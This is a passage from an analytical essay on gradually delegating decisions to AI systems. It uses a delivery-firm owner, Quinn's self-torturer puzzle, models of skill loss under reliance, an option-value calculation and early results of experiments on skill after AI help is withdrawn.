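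*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. The owner could delegate all ten kinds of decision and still keep these ways, for instance by employing a manager who sets some of the prices every month. Her endpoint is bad because she loses them.

If she knows the risks, she faces an ordinary gamble and can refuse the handover that makes it a bad one. Something like Quinn's puzzle remains only if she finds the risk added by each handover acceptable but the total risk unacceptable, as with the smoker and his cigarettes. It seems more likely that she underestimates the risk of something she has never seen happen, which is simply a mistake.

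### An owner who has come to approve

Finally, suppose that in the first quarter she would have hated the thought of owning a firm she doesn't run, but by the tenth she likes it. She has taken up sailing and can't remember why pricing mattered to her.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting* (1984/85) discusses decisions that change the person who makes them, such as emigrating to build a new society or giving up a throne for love. Such a decision alters the beliefs and desires the person uses to judge whether it was rational. Ullmann-Margalit calls these the person's "rationality base". Before the decision, the person can judge only by the old base and cannot know what the new one will be like.

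In a note to her later essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a person who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became boring just as he had predicted, and was happy. His earlier self did not want the preferences that his later self was glad to have. She asks who can say whether he chose right.

OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, raises the same question about adopting a child. A person could decide by her current values, those of her possible future selves, or a compromise between them, but it is not clear how to strike one. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts such choices with deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, for which the usual strategies work well enough.

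This version is not Quinn's puzzle. The self-torturer's preferences are circular at a single time, and he ends up miserable. The owner at first prefers no delegation to full delegation and later prefers the reverse, but her preferences at each time can be consistent. Her case raises a different puzzle, which is whether her earlier or later self has the authority to judge.

A distinction in Ullmann-Margalit's essay helps somewhat here. She separates local changes, in which new evidence alters some beliefs and the rest follow predictably, from changes in how a person assigns value. An owner who learns that the system sets better prices has changed locally, and her earlier self would probably accept the result if she saw the same evidence. If she instead stops caring about running a firm, evidence about prices doesn't explain the change, and her earlier self has no reason to defer to her later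 self.

How she came to approve also matters. *Who's in Charge?* points out that coercion, manipulation or other pressures can lead a person to act effectively on values that are not authentically hers. If the system spent two years telling her that delegation suited her, her approval is poor evidence that it does. This is a practical problem, because users sometimes approve of conversations that researchers judge disempowering. Her approval is still some evidence, though. People do discover that they don't miss things they expected to miss, and her earlier self, who had never tried giving up pricing, was guessing about whether she would miss it.

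### The best place to stop may be in the middle

Even when full delegation is clearly worse than none, the early handovers may have been right. If the self-torturer does best to stop at setting 300, as in White's illustration, the first 300 turns were good, however terrible setting 1000 is. Similarly, the owner in the ten-handover calculation was best off after four handovers, although ten left her worse off than none.

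The reverse can also happen. Suppose her position is worth 0 at the start, 9 after six handovers and 2 after ten. She is better off at the end than at the start and would not choose to go back, so she is not a self-torturer. But she has lost 7 by continuing past the sixth handover. Showing that full delegation is better than none therefore does not show that she should delegate everything.

She also has more choices than the self-torturer, whose settings lie on a single line. She can delegate or keep each of her ten kinds of decision, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements. Her path from routes to the sale of the firm passes through only eleven of them. The best arrangement may lie off that path, such as delegating routes and complaints while keeping drivers' schedules. If she regrets her position after eight handovers, she need not return to her position after four. She could take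 back only borrowing, which she handed over in the eighth quarter, or only schedules, which she handed over in the second.

### What she can find out beforehand

The owner doesn't have the self-torturer's weekly test, so she has to design her own tests, and how much she can learn from them varies greatly with the kind of decision.

She can easily test whether the system's routes save fuel. Suppose that the fuel a van uses in a day varies by about 10 percent around its average and that the system's routes would save 3 percent. Each day she sends six of her twelve vans out on the system's routes and the other six on her own routes. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs about 175 van-days of each, which takes about a month.

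Hiring is far harder to test. Suppose that 80 percent of the drivers the system chooses stay for a year, against 70 percent of those she chooses. To detect this larger difference equally reliably, she needs nearly 300 drivers chosen by each, which would take almost 150 years if the firm hires four drivers a year. She has no sample at all for the sale of the firm. She therefore has good evidence for the early handovers but hardly any for the late ones, and a successful trial on routes is little evidence of how the system would judge a buyer.

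The supplier could help by pooling records. A thousand firms like hers would together hire 4,000 drivers a year, more than enough for the comparison. She would then have to trust the supplier's figures and assume that her firm resembles the others.

The system also changes between her tests. The same version would have to choose the 300 drivers, but a new model may replace it within a year. The new version will often be better, so an early test may make full delegation look worse than it will be. She might be right to keep contracts from the system in the first quarter but wrong to do so in the sixth. The self-torturer, by contrast, never has to revise what he learned in the first week about setting 700.

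The self-torturer also doesn't lose his ability to feel pain through disuse, whereas the owner may lose some of her judgement once she stops making decisions herself. She can still read fuel use and delivery times off a meter or a clock, even if she hasn't planned a route for years, but she needs judgement to decide whether a refund was fair or a driver deserved dismissal. If that judgement weakens, she will be worse at assessing the system where she can't rely on measurements, and she might miss its mistakes or fail to see how much it has improved.

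### Could she have planned it?

White's rule holds a person to plans she could have made, and it forbids a step when five conditions are met. The self-torturer's dial meets all five, but delegation to a changing system meets some only in part.

| White's condition | The self-torturer | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset, the person could have planned for the whole stretch | Yes. He knows the rules, the payments and how each setting feels | Only in outline |
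| Some of those plans would have been unreasonable | Yes, such as going to 1000 | Yes, such as delegating everything whatever the results |
| The person knew this or should have known it | Yes, from the first week | For crude plans, yes. For most others, no |
| Taking the step fits no reasonable plan that is still open, but refusing it fits one | Yes, past about 300 in White's illustration | It depends on how good the system turns out to be |
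| Nothing relevant has changed in ways the person could not have foreseen | Yes. The dial and the rules stay the same | Often no |

The more detailed a plan is, the more a person must know to make it. White can reasonably plan to take a holiday next summer without knowing much about next summer, but he could not have planned last week how long to spend on email today. A plan by the owner to stop at exactly the seventh handover would be like the email plan. A plan to keep hiring decisions for herself, or to delegate a further kind of decision only after a fair trial, would be more like the holiday plan. It would rule out some routes, though she still would not know where she would end up.

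The last condition excuses less than it may seem to. An owner who knows that suppliers replace their models can foresee that hers will change, even if she can't foresee how. She should plan for updates in general, by testing again after each one, and she can't use an update to excuse having had no plan. But a real surprise, such as a sudden collapse in the supplier's prices, releases her from an earlier plan, and she has to think again.

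If she can foresee only three quarters ahead and makes a new plan whenever the old one runs out, each plan starts from wherever the last one left her. Her baseline would therefore shift as the self-torturer's does, just less often. A self-torturer who could foresee only fifty settings at a time might find setting 350 better than 300 without noticing that it was worse than 200. White gives priority to the longest period for which a person could have planned, but that doesn't help her if she could never foresee more than three quarters.

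White bases the rule on responsibility. If the self-torturer advances from 399 to 400, people can ask him to defend going from 0 to 400, because he knew or should have known that he was doing this. The owner's responsibility may build up more slowly. In the second quarter she can fairly say that she was only trying out schedules. By the ninth handover she knows she has already delegated eight kinds of decision, so "it was only hiring" is a weak defence.

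White also applies the rule to a promise, in an example that bears on owners who find it hard to go back. You promise to bring home milk, then have a beer with friends until the nearest shop closes. The longer walk to the late shop is no excuse, because your own choice made the walk longer. Likewise, suppose the owner promised her drivers a personal hearing before any dismissal. If she delegates dismissals and stops getting to know the drivers, hearings become slow and awkward for her, but she still owes the drivers those hearings.

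### Drifting into a large decision

Many people never ask where a series of handovers will lead. Ullmann-Margalit says that a person is drifting when she makes a big decision through small steps, knowing that each step is a decision but not realizing that any of them is big. She sees only in retrospect that the steps settled the shape of her life. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom Ullmann-Margalit cites, describe people getting locked into a career or a marriage through a succession of small commitments, without deciding on it. They also report a study that found the same pattern in the careers of lawbreakers.

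The self-torturer is not a drifter, because he can feel setting 1000 in the first week. The owner who delegates one kind of decision each quarter could easily be one. She knows she is deciding about refunds or fuel, but it may never occur to her that she is deciding whether to keep running a firm. The writer who could not tell which of his week's decisions were his own fits the definition less well, because he hardly noticed he was deciding anything.

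Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a drifter may sometimes be deceiving herself, if she ignored the signs and an informed spectator could see that she was taking the first step on a course she could not reverse. White's condition that the person "should have known" raises much the same issue. An owner who has read her supplier's brochure, which describes a firm that runs itself, can hardly claim that she didn't know where delegation could lead.

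Yet Ullmann-Margalit advises someone who knowingly faces a big decision to break it into small, reversible steps. A couple may live together before they marry, and a professor with an offer from a foreign university may first teach there for a term. Sunstein gives similar advice to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected bad consequences, which describes the owner in her first quarter. Gradual delegation may therefore be her most sensible option.

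From outside, an owner who follows this advice and an owner who drifts can look the same for several quarters. The cautious owner knows what the steps could add up to and makes sure she can reverse each one, while the drifter does neither. The self-torturer can't follow the advice, but he needs it less because he can test every setting. The owner has no such test, so she relies on being able to reverse a step. The strategy stops working if it takes too much effort to resume a decision and make it as well as before.

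### From a whole society to one firm

The best-known argument that the endpoint is bad concerns a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that the economy, culture and the state currently serve human preferences fairly well, partly because they depend on people. For example, a state funded by taxes on workers has more reason to keep them healthy and content than one funded by taxes on automated firms. If AI systems replace people as workers, managers, artists and officials, people lose much of their means of steering these institutions. In *Position*, the version published at a machine learning conference, Kulveit et al. (2025) add that the three domains may reinforce one another's decline. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture alter how people vote and what they buy. They argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible,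 which they count as an existential catastrophe.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that the argument seems to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. The post argues that people are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursued the aims people intended, might do better and even increase their effective control. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. The critic has in mind something like the owner who cares about results and has a system that will go on serving her. The post also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge.

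In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter defending the paper argues that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives would not necessarily solve problems that require many parties to cooperate. For example, if local governments in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might find more sophisticated ways to prevent a settlement. The commenter is uncertain, and says the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

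Another reader, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, thinks AI will more plausibly concentrate power in a few human hands than disempower everyone. He expects AI systems to be faithful enough for their makers to prevent egregious lying and tampering with measurements. But he concedes that if this or either of two other safeguards were lost, it would be hard to regain because of the feedback loops the paper describes.

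In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the paper and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, which uses the image of a frog in slowly heated water, include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise, and resist, so that the course of events may branch or reverse. He doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds, since he also lists lock-in among the mechanisms at work. His criticism is a reason to doubt that the endpoint is inevitable, but it doesn't settle whether the endpoint would be bad.

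Much of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not apply to a single firm. The owner's claim on the profits rests on property law, which doesn't require her to be useful. If the system runs the firm badly, customers leave and drivers quit, so she gets some of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. She can also appeal to courts and newspapers outside the firm, whereas a society has nobody outside it to appeal to. She does not need to coordinate with anyone to switch the system off, so the arms-race example does not apply within her firm.

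The link between taking part and having influence does carry over. *Who's in Charge?* describes how people excluded from a system have fewer ways to influence it and to express their values through it. The owner who no longer talks to suppliers or drivers has fewer chances to notice problems and fewer ways to fix them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recounts three routes to disempowerment: AI systems may dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or take over the main role in determining the future. Only the last clearly fits the owner. Nobody coerces her and she may be richer than before, but the system determines what happens to her firm.

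Whether she can take pricing back also depends on how many other firms have delegated it. If hers is the only delivery firm in town that lets an AI system set its prices, she can hire someone from a competitor who still knows how to do it. If all the firms have delegated pricing for ten years, there may be nobody with that skill left to hire.

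## Mathematical models: when does delegation become hard to undo?

In Quinn's puzzle, the self-torturer can never go back to a lower setting. This rule is the same at setting 900 as at setting 3, and he knows about it before he starts. The owner of the delivery firm is instead held back by the reversal cost, which is whatever it takes to resume a delegated decision and make it as well as she did before. In the week after she hands over pricing, the reversal cost is almost nothing, because she can open her old spreadsheet and carry on. Five years later, it might be months of bad quotes, or the salary of someone who still knows the trade.

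How quickly delegation becomes harder to undo depends on how her skill changes with her reliance, the share of her decisions that goes to the system. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this relationship. Neither rests on much data, but one can use them to work out where a step becomes hard to undo and why.

### Skill and reliance as a pair of equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest. The model fits a single kind of decision better than the owner's ten handovers. Suppose the tasks are price quotes for delivery jobs, a hundred a week. The person's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is faultless. Her reliance, p, is the share of quotes the system sets. The system's own skill, a, is fixed. The loss (1 − s)² measures how far work of skill s falls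 short of perfect, so skill 0.5 means a loss of 0.25 and skill 0.9 a loss of 0.01.

Her skill changes like this:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

The square bracket contains a learning term and a forgetting term. She learns from the share of quotes she sets herself, 1 − p, and learns more the further she is from perfect. She forgets through the share she doesn't set, p, and loses more the more skill she has. The number d is the strength of forgetting relative to learning, and Huang and Vishnoi use 2. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows every change near either end. They chose this factor for mathematical reasons and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

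Her reliance changes like this:

rate of change of p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The bracket compares the loss on her own quotes with the loss on the system's, and she shifts work toward whichever has the smaller loss. The number k, set to 3, is the speed at which her habits respond.

Suppose a person with skill 0.4 and reliance 0.3 uses a system of skill 0.5. Her loss is 0.36 and the system's is 0.25, so her reliance rises at a rate of 3 × 0.21 × 0.11, or about 0.07 per unit of time. Her skill also rises, at about 0.04, because at this level of reliance she still learns more than she forgets.

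If she kept her reliance at a fixed level, only the first equation would matter. Her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + d·p), wherever it started. With d = 2, her skill would settle at 0.5 for a reliance of one third and 0.33 for a reliance of one half. She would lose only a limited amount of skill by delegating, and her skill would rise again if she delegated less.

When reliance responds to results, a person can end up with either full skill and no reliance or no skill and full reliance. Between these outcomes is a single unstable balance point, where the person and the system do equally good work and learning exactly offsets forgetting. If the system's skill is 0.5, this point is at skill 0.5 and reliance one third. A dividing line runs through it, from no skill and no reliance to full skill and full reliance. Anyone who starts below the line ends up with full skill, and anyone who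 starts above it becomes lastingly dependent.

### Two owners, three quotes apart

Anna and Beth own similar firms. Each sets prices with skill 0.5 and uses a system of skill 0.5. Anna lets the system set 32 of every hundred quotes, just below the dividing line, and Beth lets it set 35, just above it. The following figures come from solving Huang and Vishnoi's equations in small steps and are not in their paper.

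| Time | Anna's skill | Anna's reliance | Beth's skill | Beth's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The units of time have no fixed length, so the model can't tell Beth whether she has twelve weeks or twelve years.

At the start, the three extra quotes make no difference to Beth's results. She and the system are equally good, so her average loss is 0.25 however she divides the work. For a while the two owners' skills diverge too slowly for either to notice. At time 4 they differ by 0.04.

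Then Beth's results get worse, because she still sets many quotes herself and her pricing skill is declining. Her average loss peaks at about 0.31 around time 9, then falls again because the system takes over the quotes she now sets badly. From then on, handing over another quote improves her results compared with her current position, but only because earlier delegation has damaged her own pricing.

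Judged by results alone, Beth's endpoint is not clearly worse than her start, unlike setting 1000. When the system sets every quote, her loss is 0.25, the same as at the start. If the system had a skill of 0.6, her loss would end at 0.16, lower than at the start. But Beth has fallen behind Anna, whose loss at time 12 is 0.09, and she has become vulnerable to losing the system. If the supplier went bankrupt at time 12, she would have to set every quote herself with skill 0.17, and her loss would jump to 0.69.

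Huang and Vishnoi prove a general version of the comparison with Anna. A person who starts out less skilled than the system may do better work with it at first, but after some finite time she does worse than she would have without it. For example, a person of skill 0.4 would reach the system's 0.5 on her own in about 0.7 units of time, and any advantage from delegating ends by then.

This result depends on the model's optimistic assumption that people who work alone improve until they are perfect. An owner who has been setting prices for fifteen years has probably stopped improving. If her skill would have stayed at 0.5 without the system, ending up with a system of skill 0.5 does not worsen her results, though she is just as exposed if it fails.

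### A step that decides and a dial that moves

No single notch on Quinn's dial is decisive. Setting 334 is almost the same as setting 333, and a man who reaches it can stay there for the rest of his life. In the model, however, raising reliance from 0.32 to 0.35 crosses a threshold that determines where the person ends up, though nothing changes that day. She can't feel herself cross it, and to work out where it is she would have to know her own skill, the system's skill and both rates.

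The line is less sharp if Beth's impressions are unreliable, as they surely are. Huang and Vishnoi added random noise to the way reliance responds to results and simulated many people from each starting point. People who started far from the line nearly always ended up where they would have without noise, while those who started close to it could go either way. With noise, Beth's three extra quotes make dependence more likely but no longer certain.

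Tenenbaum and Raffman's principle of non-segmentation concerns a single choice between neighbouring settings with nothing to follow, a kind of choice Beth can't make because something always follows. The self-torturer can stay put every week, which leaves the dial where it is. Beth's reliance climbs from 0.35 to 0.97 even though she makes no further decision to delegate after the first day, because she goes by results, as people do with any tool that works.

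Beth could create a stopping point by making a rule. If she fixed her reliance at 0.35 and ignored later results, her skill would settle at 0.48. Anna's would settle at 0.52 if she did the same at 0.32. The three quotes would then matter about as little as one notch on the dial. Beth's rule has to do more than the self-torturer's plan to stop, because without it she cannot even stay where she is.

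Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better system lowers the line for people at every level of skill. If the system's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the line at skill 0.5 drops from a reliance of 0.33 to about 0.18. Suppose Anna's supplier releases this upgrade at time 4, when she has a skill of 0.52 and a reliance of 0.30. The line at her level of skill drops to about 0.19, so she will become dependent, although she has changed nothing. If the upgrade comes at time 8 instead, her reliance is 0.21 and the line is at about 0.23, so she narrowly avoids dependence. Early practice therefore protects her against later upgrades, but only up to a point. For any combination of skill and reliance short of the extremes, some level of AI skill is high enough to put the person above the line.

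The line can fall even if the system does not improve, as long as the owner thinks it has, because her reliance depends on how good she believes it is. If she believes its skill is 0.6 when it is really 0.5, the line falls as far as it would if its skill had really risen to 0.6. An owner who reads fewer and fewer of the system's replies, and so sees fewer of its mistakes, could easily form such a belief.

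Responding faster to results can help or hurt her. If she is less skilled than the system, a faster response lowers the line, because she comes to prefer the system before she has learned much. If she is more skilled, it raises the line, because she soon notices that her own work is better.

### The growing price of going back

Beth could turn back at any point by cutting her reliance below the line, but because the line slopes, the more skill she has lost, the further she must cut. With the system at skill 0.5, the line is at a reliance of about 0.24 for skill 0.4, about 0.15 for skill 0.3 and about 0.07 for skill 0.2. So if she is still fairly good at pricing, she can recover while leaving almost a quarter of the quotes to the system, but if she has become bad at it, she must set nearly all of them herself.

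Suppose she goes further and stops delegating completely until her skill is back at 0.5. We can calculate from the first equation how long this takes and how much worse her quotes are in the meantime than the system's would have been.

| When Beth turns back | Her skill | Her reliance | Reliance she must get below | Time to regain skill 0.5 | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
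| Time 8 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Time 12 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.48 |

The last column shows Beth's reversal cost, which starts at zero, grows about twentyfold between time 4 and time 8, and then grows tenfold between time 8 and time 12. She loses almost nothing by going back early on, when she has no reason to want to, but she loses a lot by going back later.

Even at time 12, however, she can recover in a fifth of the time it took her to lose the skill. In this model, only her habit of following results keeps her dependent. If she sets her own quotes, her results will be worse for a while than the system's would have been, and because she goes by results, she will go back to it. To recover, she has to accept worse quotes for long enough to regain the skill.

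An owner could monitor her loss of skill by testing herself. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes having a person do the task at regular intervals with the AI switched off. Her drift is the change in her unaided performance divided by the time between tests. Beth might set every quote herself for one week each quarter. If each test measured her skill exactly, her drift would be −0.006 per unit of time between time 0 and time 4, and −0.055 between time 8 and time 12. The drift is therefore hardest to detect early, when it is easiest to reverse.

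A test can even come out well for someone on the wrong side of the line. The person who starts at skill 0.4 and reliance 0.3 is above the line, which is at reliance 0.24 for that skill. Her skill rises to about 0.43 before it falls, so an early test would reassure her. She would do better to track her reliance as well, because it grows from the first day.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Huang and Vishnoi tried several other versions of the model. In one, the system is good at some quotes and bad at others. In another, the person has two skills, and in a third, the system keeps improving. They also changed the formula for loss. Every version still had two endpoints with a boundary between them, though for some versions they have simulations but no proof.

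If the owner reads what the system produces and learns from it, her skill under full delegation settles at b·a/(b + d) instead of falling to zero, where b is the strength of this kind of learning. If b is 1, d is 2 and the system's skill a is 0.5, her skill settles at about 0.17. She remains dependent on the system, but she keeps a little skill and would have less to regain if she stopped delegating.

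All of these versions assume that people delegate more when the system does better and that they lose skill they don't use. If either assumption is false, there is no dividing line. An owner who likes setting prices might go on doing so even when the system is better at it. And if the quality of the system's work depended entirely on the skill of the person directing it, she would never see a gap between its work and her own that could change how much she relied on it. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as stylised and do not fit it to data, though they explain how someone could do so with repeated tasks, some of which people do alone.

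They also compare remedies. One is for the person to cut her reliance faster whenever her own work beats the system's. This would help Anna but not Beth, whose work never beats the system's after the first day. Another is to treat each delegated task as if the system had done it slightly worse than it did, to account for the lost practice. If Beth added 0.11 to the system's loss of 0.25, she would judge its skill to be 0.4. The line at her own level of skill would then be above 0.43, and at a reliance of 0.35 she would recover. She would be counting her future loss of skill in advance, which the owner who saw only a quarter of her costs failed to do.

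### Relearning from almost nothing

In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, the forces are the same, but the way back looks much worse. In the letters used above, their equation for skill is:

rate of change of s = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − β·s·p

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a new relearning term. Park and colleagues assume that people build new skill on the skill they have, so without ε a person with no skill would learn nothing however much she practised. The term represents what training can give someone who starts from nothing, and they set it at 0.01. It has no effect if she delegates everything, because 1 − p is then zero. To recover, she needs some capacity to relearn and must also take back some of the work.

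Park and colleagues call complete dependence "near-absorbing", meaning that escape is possible in principle but too slow to matter. With α at 0.05, a person who has lost all skill and stops delegating begins to relearn at a rate of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005 per unit of time. From this they conclude that regaining half of full skill takes about 2,000 units, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI.

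Their own equation does not support this. Relearning speeds up as skill returns, because its rate depends on s + ε. With no delegation, the equation gives about 92 units to reach half of full skill. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give recovery times of 77.8 units for an ε of 0.01 and 28 for an ε of 0.25. With β at 0.03, a person who delegates everything loses half her skill in about 23 units. Regaining half from nothing therefore takes roughly four times as long as losing half, which is a serious asymmetry but far from permanent loss.

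In the second equation of their model, a person's reliance on the AI grows when it is more capable than them, and also when everyone else relies on it more. An owner whose competitors all use the system would be drawn towards it even if she were slightly better than it at setting prices. Neither the dial nor the case of Anna and Beth includes this influence from other people.

Park and colleagues simulated a hundred people under this pressure and varied the AI's capability. Average skill ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. They call this steep drop a critical threshold. But in the equations without randomness, the skilled state stays stable until capability reaches 1. The drop comes earlier in the simulation because random fluctuations push people across the dividing line. Everyone in the simulation starts with a skill of about 0.8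 and a reliance of about 0.1. Other starting values would probably move the threshold, since the outcome depends on where people start.

Park and colleagues also simulated compulsory practice at an AI capability of 0.90. When people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, average skill ended at 0.31 instead of 0.16. They present this as preserving 92 percent more skill, which is correct, but average skill still fell by more than half from its starting value of 0.8. When people had to do two fifths of their tasks without AI, it ended at 0.53.

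### How little the data tell

Huang and Vishnoi don't claim that their model fits reality, but Park and colleagues do claim this for theirs. They estimate how fast people forget in four fields, including schooling and aviation, from published studies of people who had worked with AI or automation. For each field, they take one figure, the decline in ability after a certain period, and calculate the rate of forgetting that would produce it.

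This kind of calculation will always fit its single data point perfectly. If a group's ability fell by 20 percent in ten weeks, the rate would be 0.022 a week, and if it fell by 60 percent, the rate would be 0.092. Park and colleagues concede that an estimate from one point in time has "zero degrees of freedom", and they say the exercise is valuable because one form of equation can describe all four fields. But a simple exponential decline can describe them just as well. These figures provide no evidence about a dividing line, which would show up only if similar people with slightly different reliance ended up far apart.

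Park and colleagues' larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of fifteen-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their three-parameter model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores. Two rival models account for slightly more but use 16 and 30 parameters, so the three-parameter model does best on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

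Park and colleagues had no record of how much schoolwork pupils handed to machines, so they measured delegation by the share of each country's population with internet access. This is a weak measure, because people use the internet for many things and pupils had hardly any AI to delegate to in those years. Many other things also changed, including curricula and, at the end of the period, pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish a cause.

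Even a perfect fit would leave the most important part of the model untested. The researchers supplied internet access to the skill equation as an external input, so they did not use the equation in which reliance responds to results. They tested only whether scores fall as internet access rises. The feedback, the two endpoints and the threshold remain assumptions or consequences of assumptions. They acknowledge that their evidence bears on the decay rates and that the threshold is a hypothesis until someone follows people over time.

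### The value of waiting

An owner who doesn't know where the line is, or whether there is one, still has to decide about the next handover. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in a paper on environmental preservation. They showed that if a step is hard to undo and better information is coming, a person has a reason to wait even if they don't dislike risk.

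Suppose handing over a decision pays the owner 2 now. In the next period she learns whether the system is good. With probability 0.7 it is good and pays her another 3. With probability 0.3 it is bad and costs her 10, unless she takes the decision back at a reversal cost of r. If she hands over now, her expected payoff is 2 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.3r, or 4.1 − 0.3r, as long as r is no more than 10. If r is higher, she would rather bear the loss of 10 than reverse. If she waits, she gives up the 2 and hands over only if she learns that the system is good, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1.

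| Reversal cost | Hand over now | Wait | Try a fifth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 or more | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Handing over now beats waiting only if r is below about 6.7. An owner could easily miss this, because handing over now is worth 1.1 even when she can't reverse at all, which is still better than never handing over. If she compares each handover only with her present arrangement, she will accept it. Over ten separate decisions of this kind, she can expect to gain 11 in total, when she would have gained 21 by waiting each time. The chance that at least one of the ten goes bad is about 97 percent. She still comes out ahead of her starting point on average, so she is not a self-torturer, but she has taken irreversible risks she could have avoided.

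The last column shows a trial in which she delegates a fifth of the decisions, gains 0.4, and learns as much as she would by delegating them all. If she can end the trial without loss, it is worth 2.5. That is always better than waiting, and better than delegating everything if r is above about 5.3. The assumption that she can end a small trial with almost no loss fits the model of Anna and Beth, in which a person who still sets most of her own quotes keeps her skill.

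Waiting helps her only if she learns something in the meantime. If other firms use the system and publish their results, she can learn from those before using it herself. If she can learn only by using it, waiting just postpones the gamble, and she should either try it on a small scale or decide now. For decisions such as the sale of her firm, she may learn nothing from either waiting or using the system.

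Quinn's chooser has no such reason to hold back. He already knows how every setting on the dial feels, so he would learn nothing from another week at his present setting and would only delay his $10,000. The owner's ignorance gives her a reason to refuse a handover today even if her preferences are orderly and she has never made a plan.

### When dependence becomes permanent

Neither model rules out taking tasks back. At time 12, Beth sets only three of every hundred quotes herself and does it badly, but her skill would recover if she took the others back. She is dependent in the sense that she won't take them back if she goes by results. Permanent loss is a stronger condition, under which she could never regain her old position by any means realistically open to her. The self-torturer meets this condition from the first notch.

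*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* lists three things that can keep delegation reversible for humanity as a whole after people have delegated a great deal: decision rights that work in practice, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Each of these has a counterpart in a single firm. The owner keeps her decision rights as long as the law and her contract with the supplier let her switch the system off and take her data with her. She can replace the system if she can hire another supplier or a person who knows how to price a delivery. The counterpart of an institution is someone in the firm who would notice a problem and whose job is to report it. If she has lost her own skill but kept all three, her reversal cost is at most the cost of hiring a good employee.

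Beth must also be able to afford to go back when she needs to. Her extra loss while she relearns is 0.05 at time 8 and 0.48 at time 12. If her firm's savings could cover an extra loss of 0.1, she could go back on her own at time 8 but would go bankrupt trying at time 12. Whether she could ever go back at that point depends on factors that neither equation includes, such as whether a bank will lend to her, whether her customers will put up with bad quotes, and whether anyone in town still sets prices by hand.

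## Controlled experiments: skill after AI help is withdrawn

In both models, people who delegate lose skill by assumption. Experiments can test whether real people do. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with AI help or alone, then take the help away and give everyone the same test. Because the groups are random, a gap in average scores too large to be luck must come from the help. Most participants are students or paid online volunteers, and many use the AI for less than an hour.

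### Fractions with an assistant that has the answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people spent about 13 minutes on fifteen fraction problems. A control group of 163 worked alone throughout. The other 191 had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. It had been given each problem and its solution in advance, so a person could type "answer?" and get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and this group did the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and everyone got the same pay however many they solved.

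People did better while they had the assistant. On the last three problems, without it, they solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. The gap in solved problems was 0.45 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.69.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from how they chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. Such people failed in the control group, but in the AI group they could copy the answers and stay in the sample. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If both groups began with the same share of people who should have been excluded,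 about 44 of the 185 who stayed in the AI group were such people. If those 44 solved a fifth of the last three problems, the others would have solved about 69 percent, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 5.

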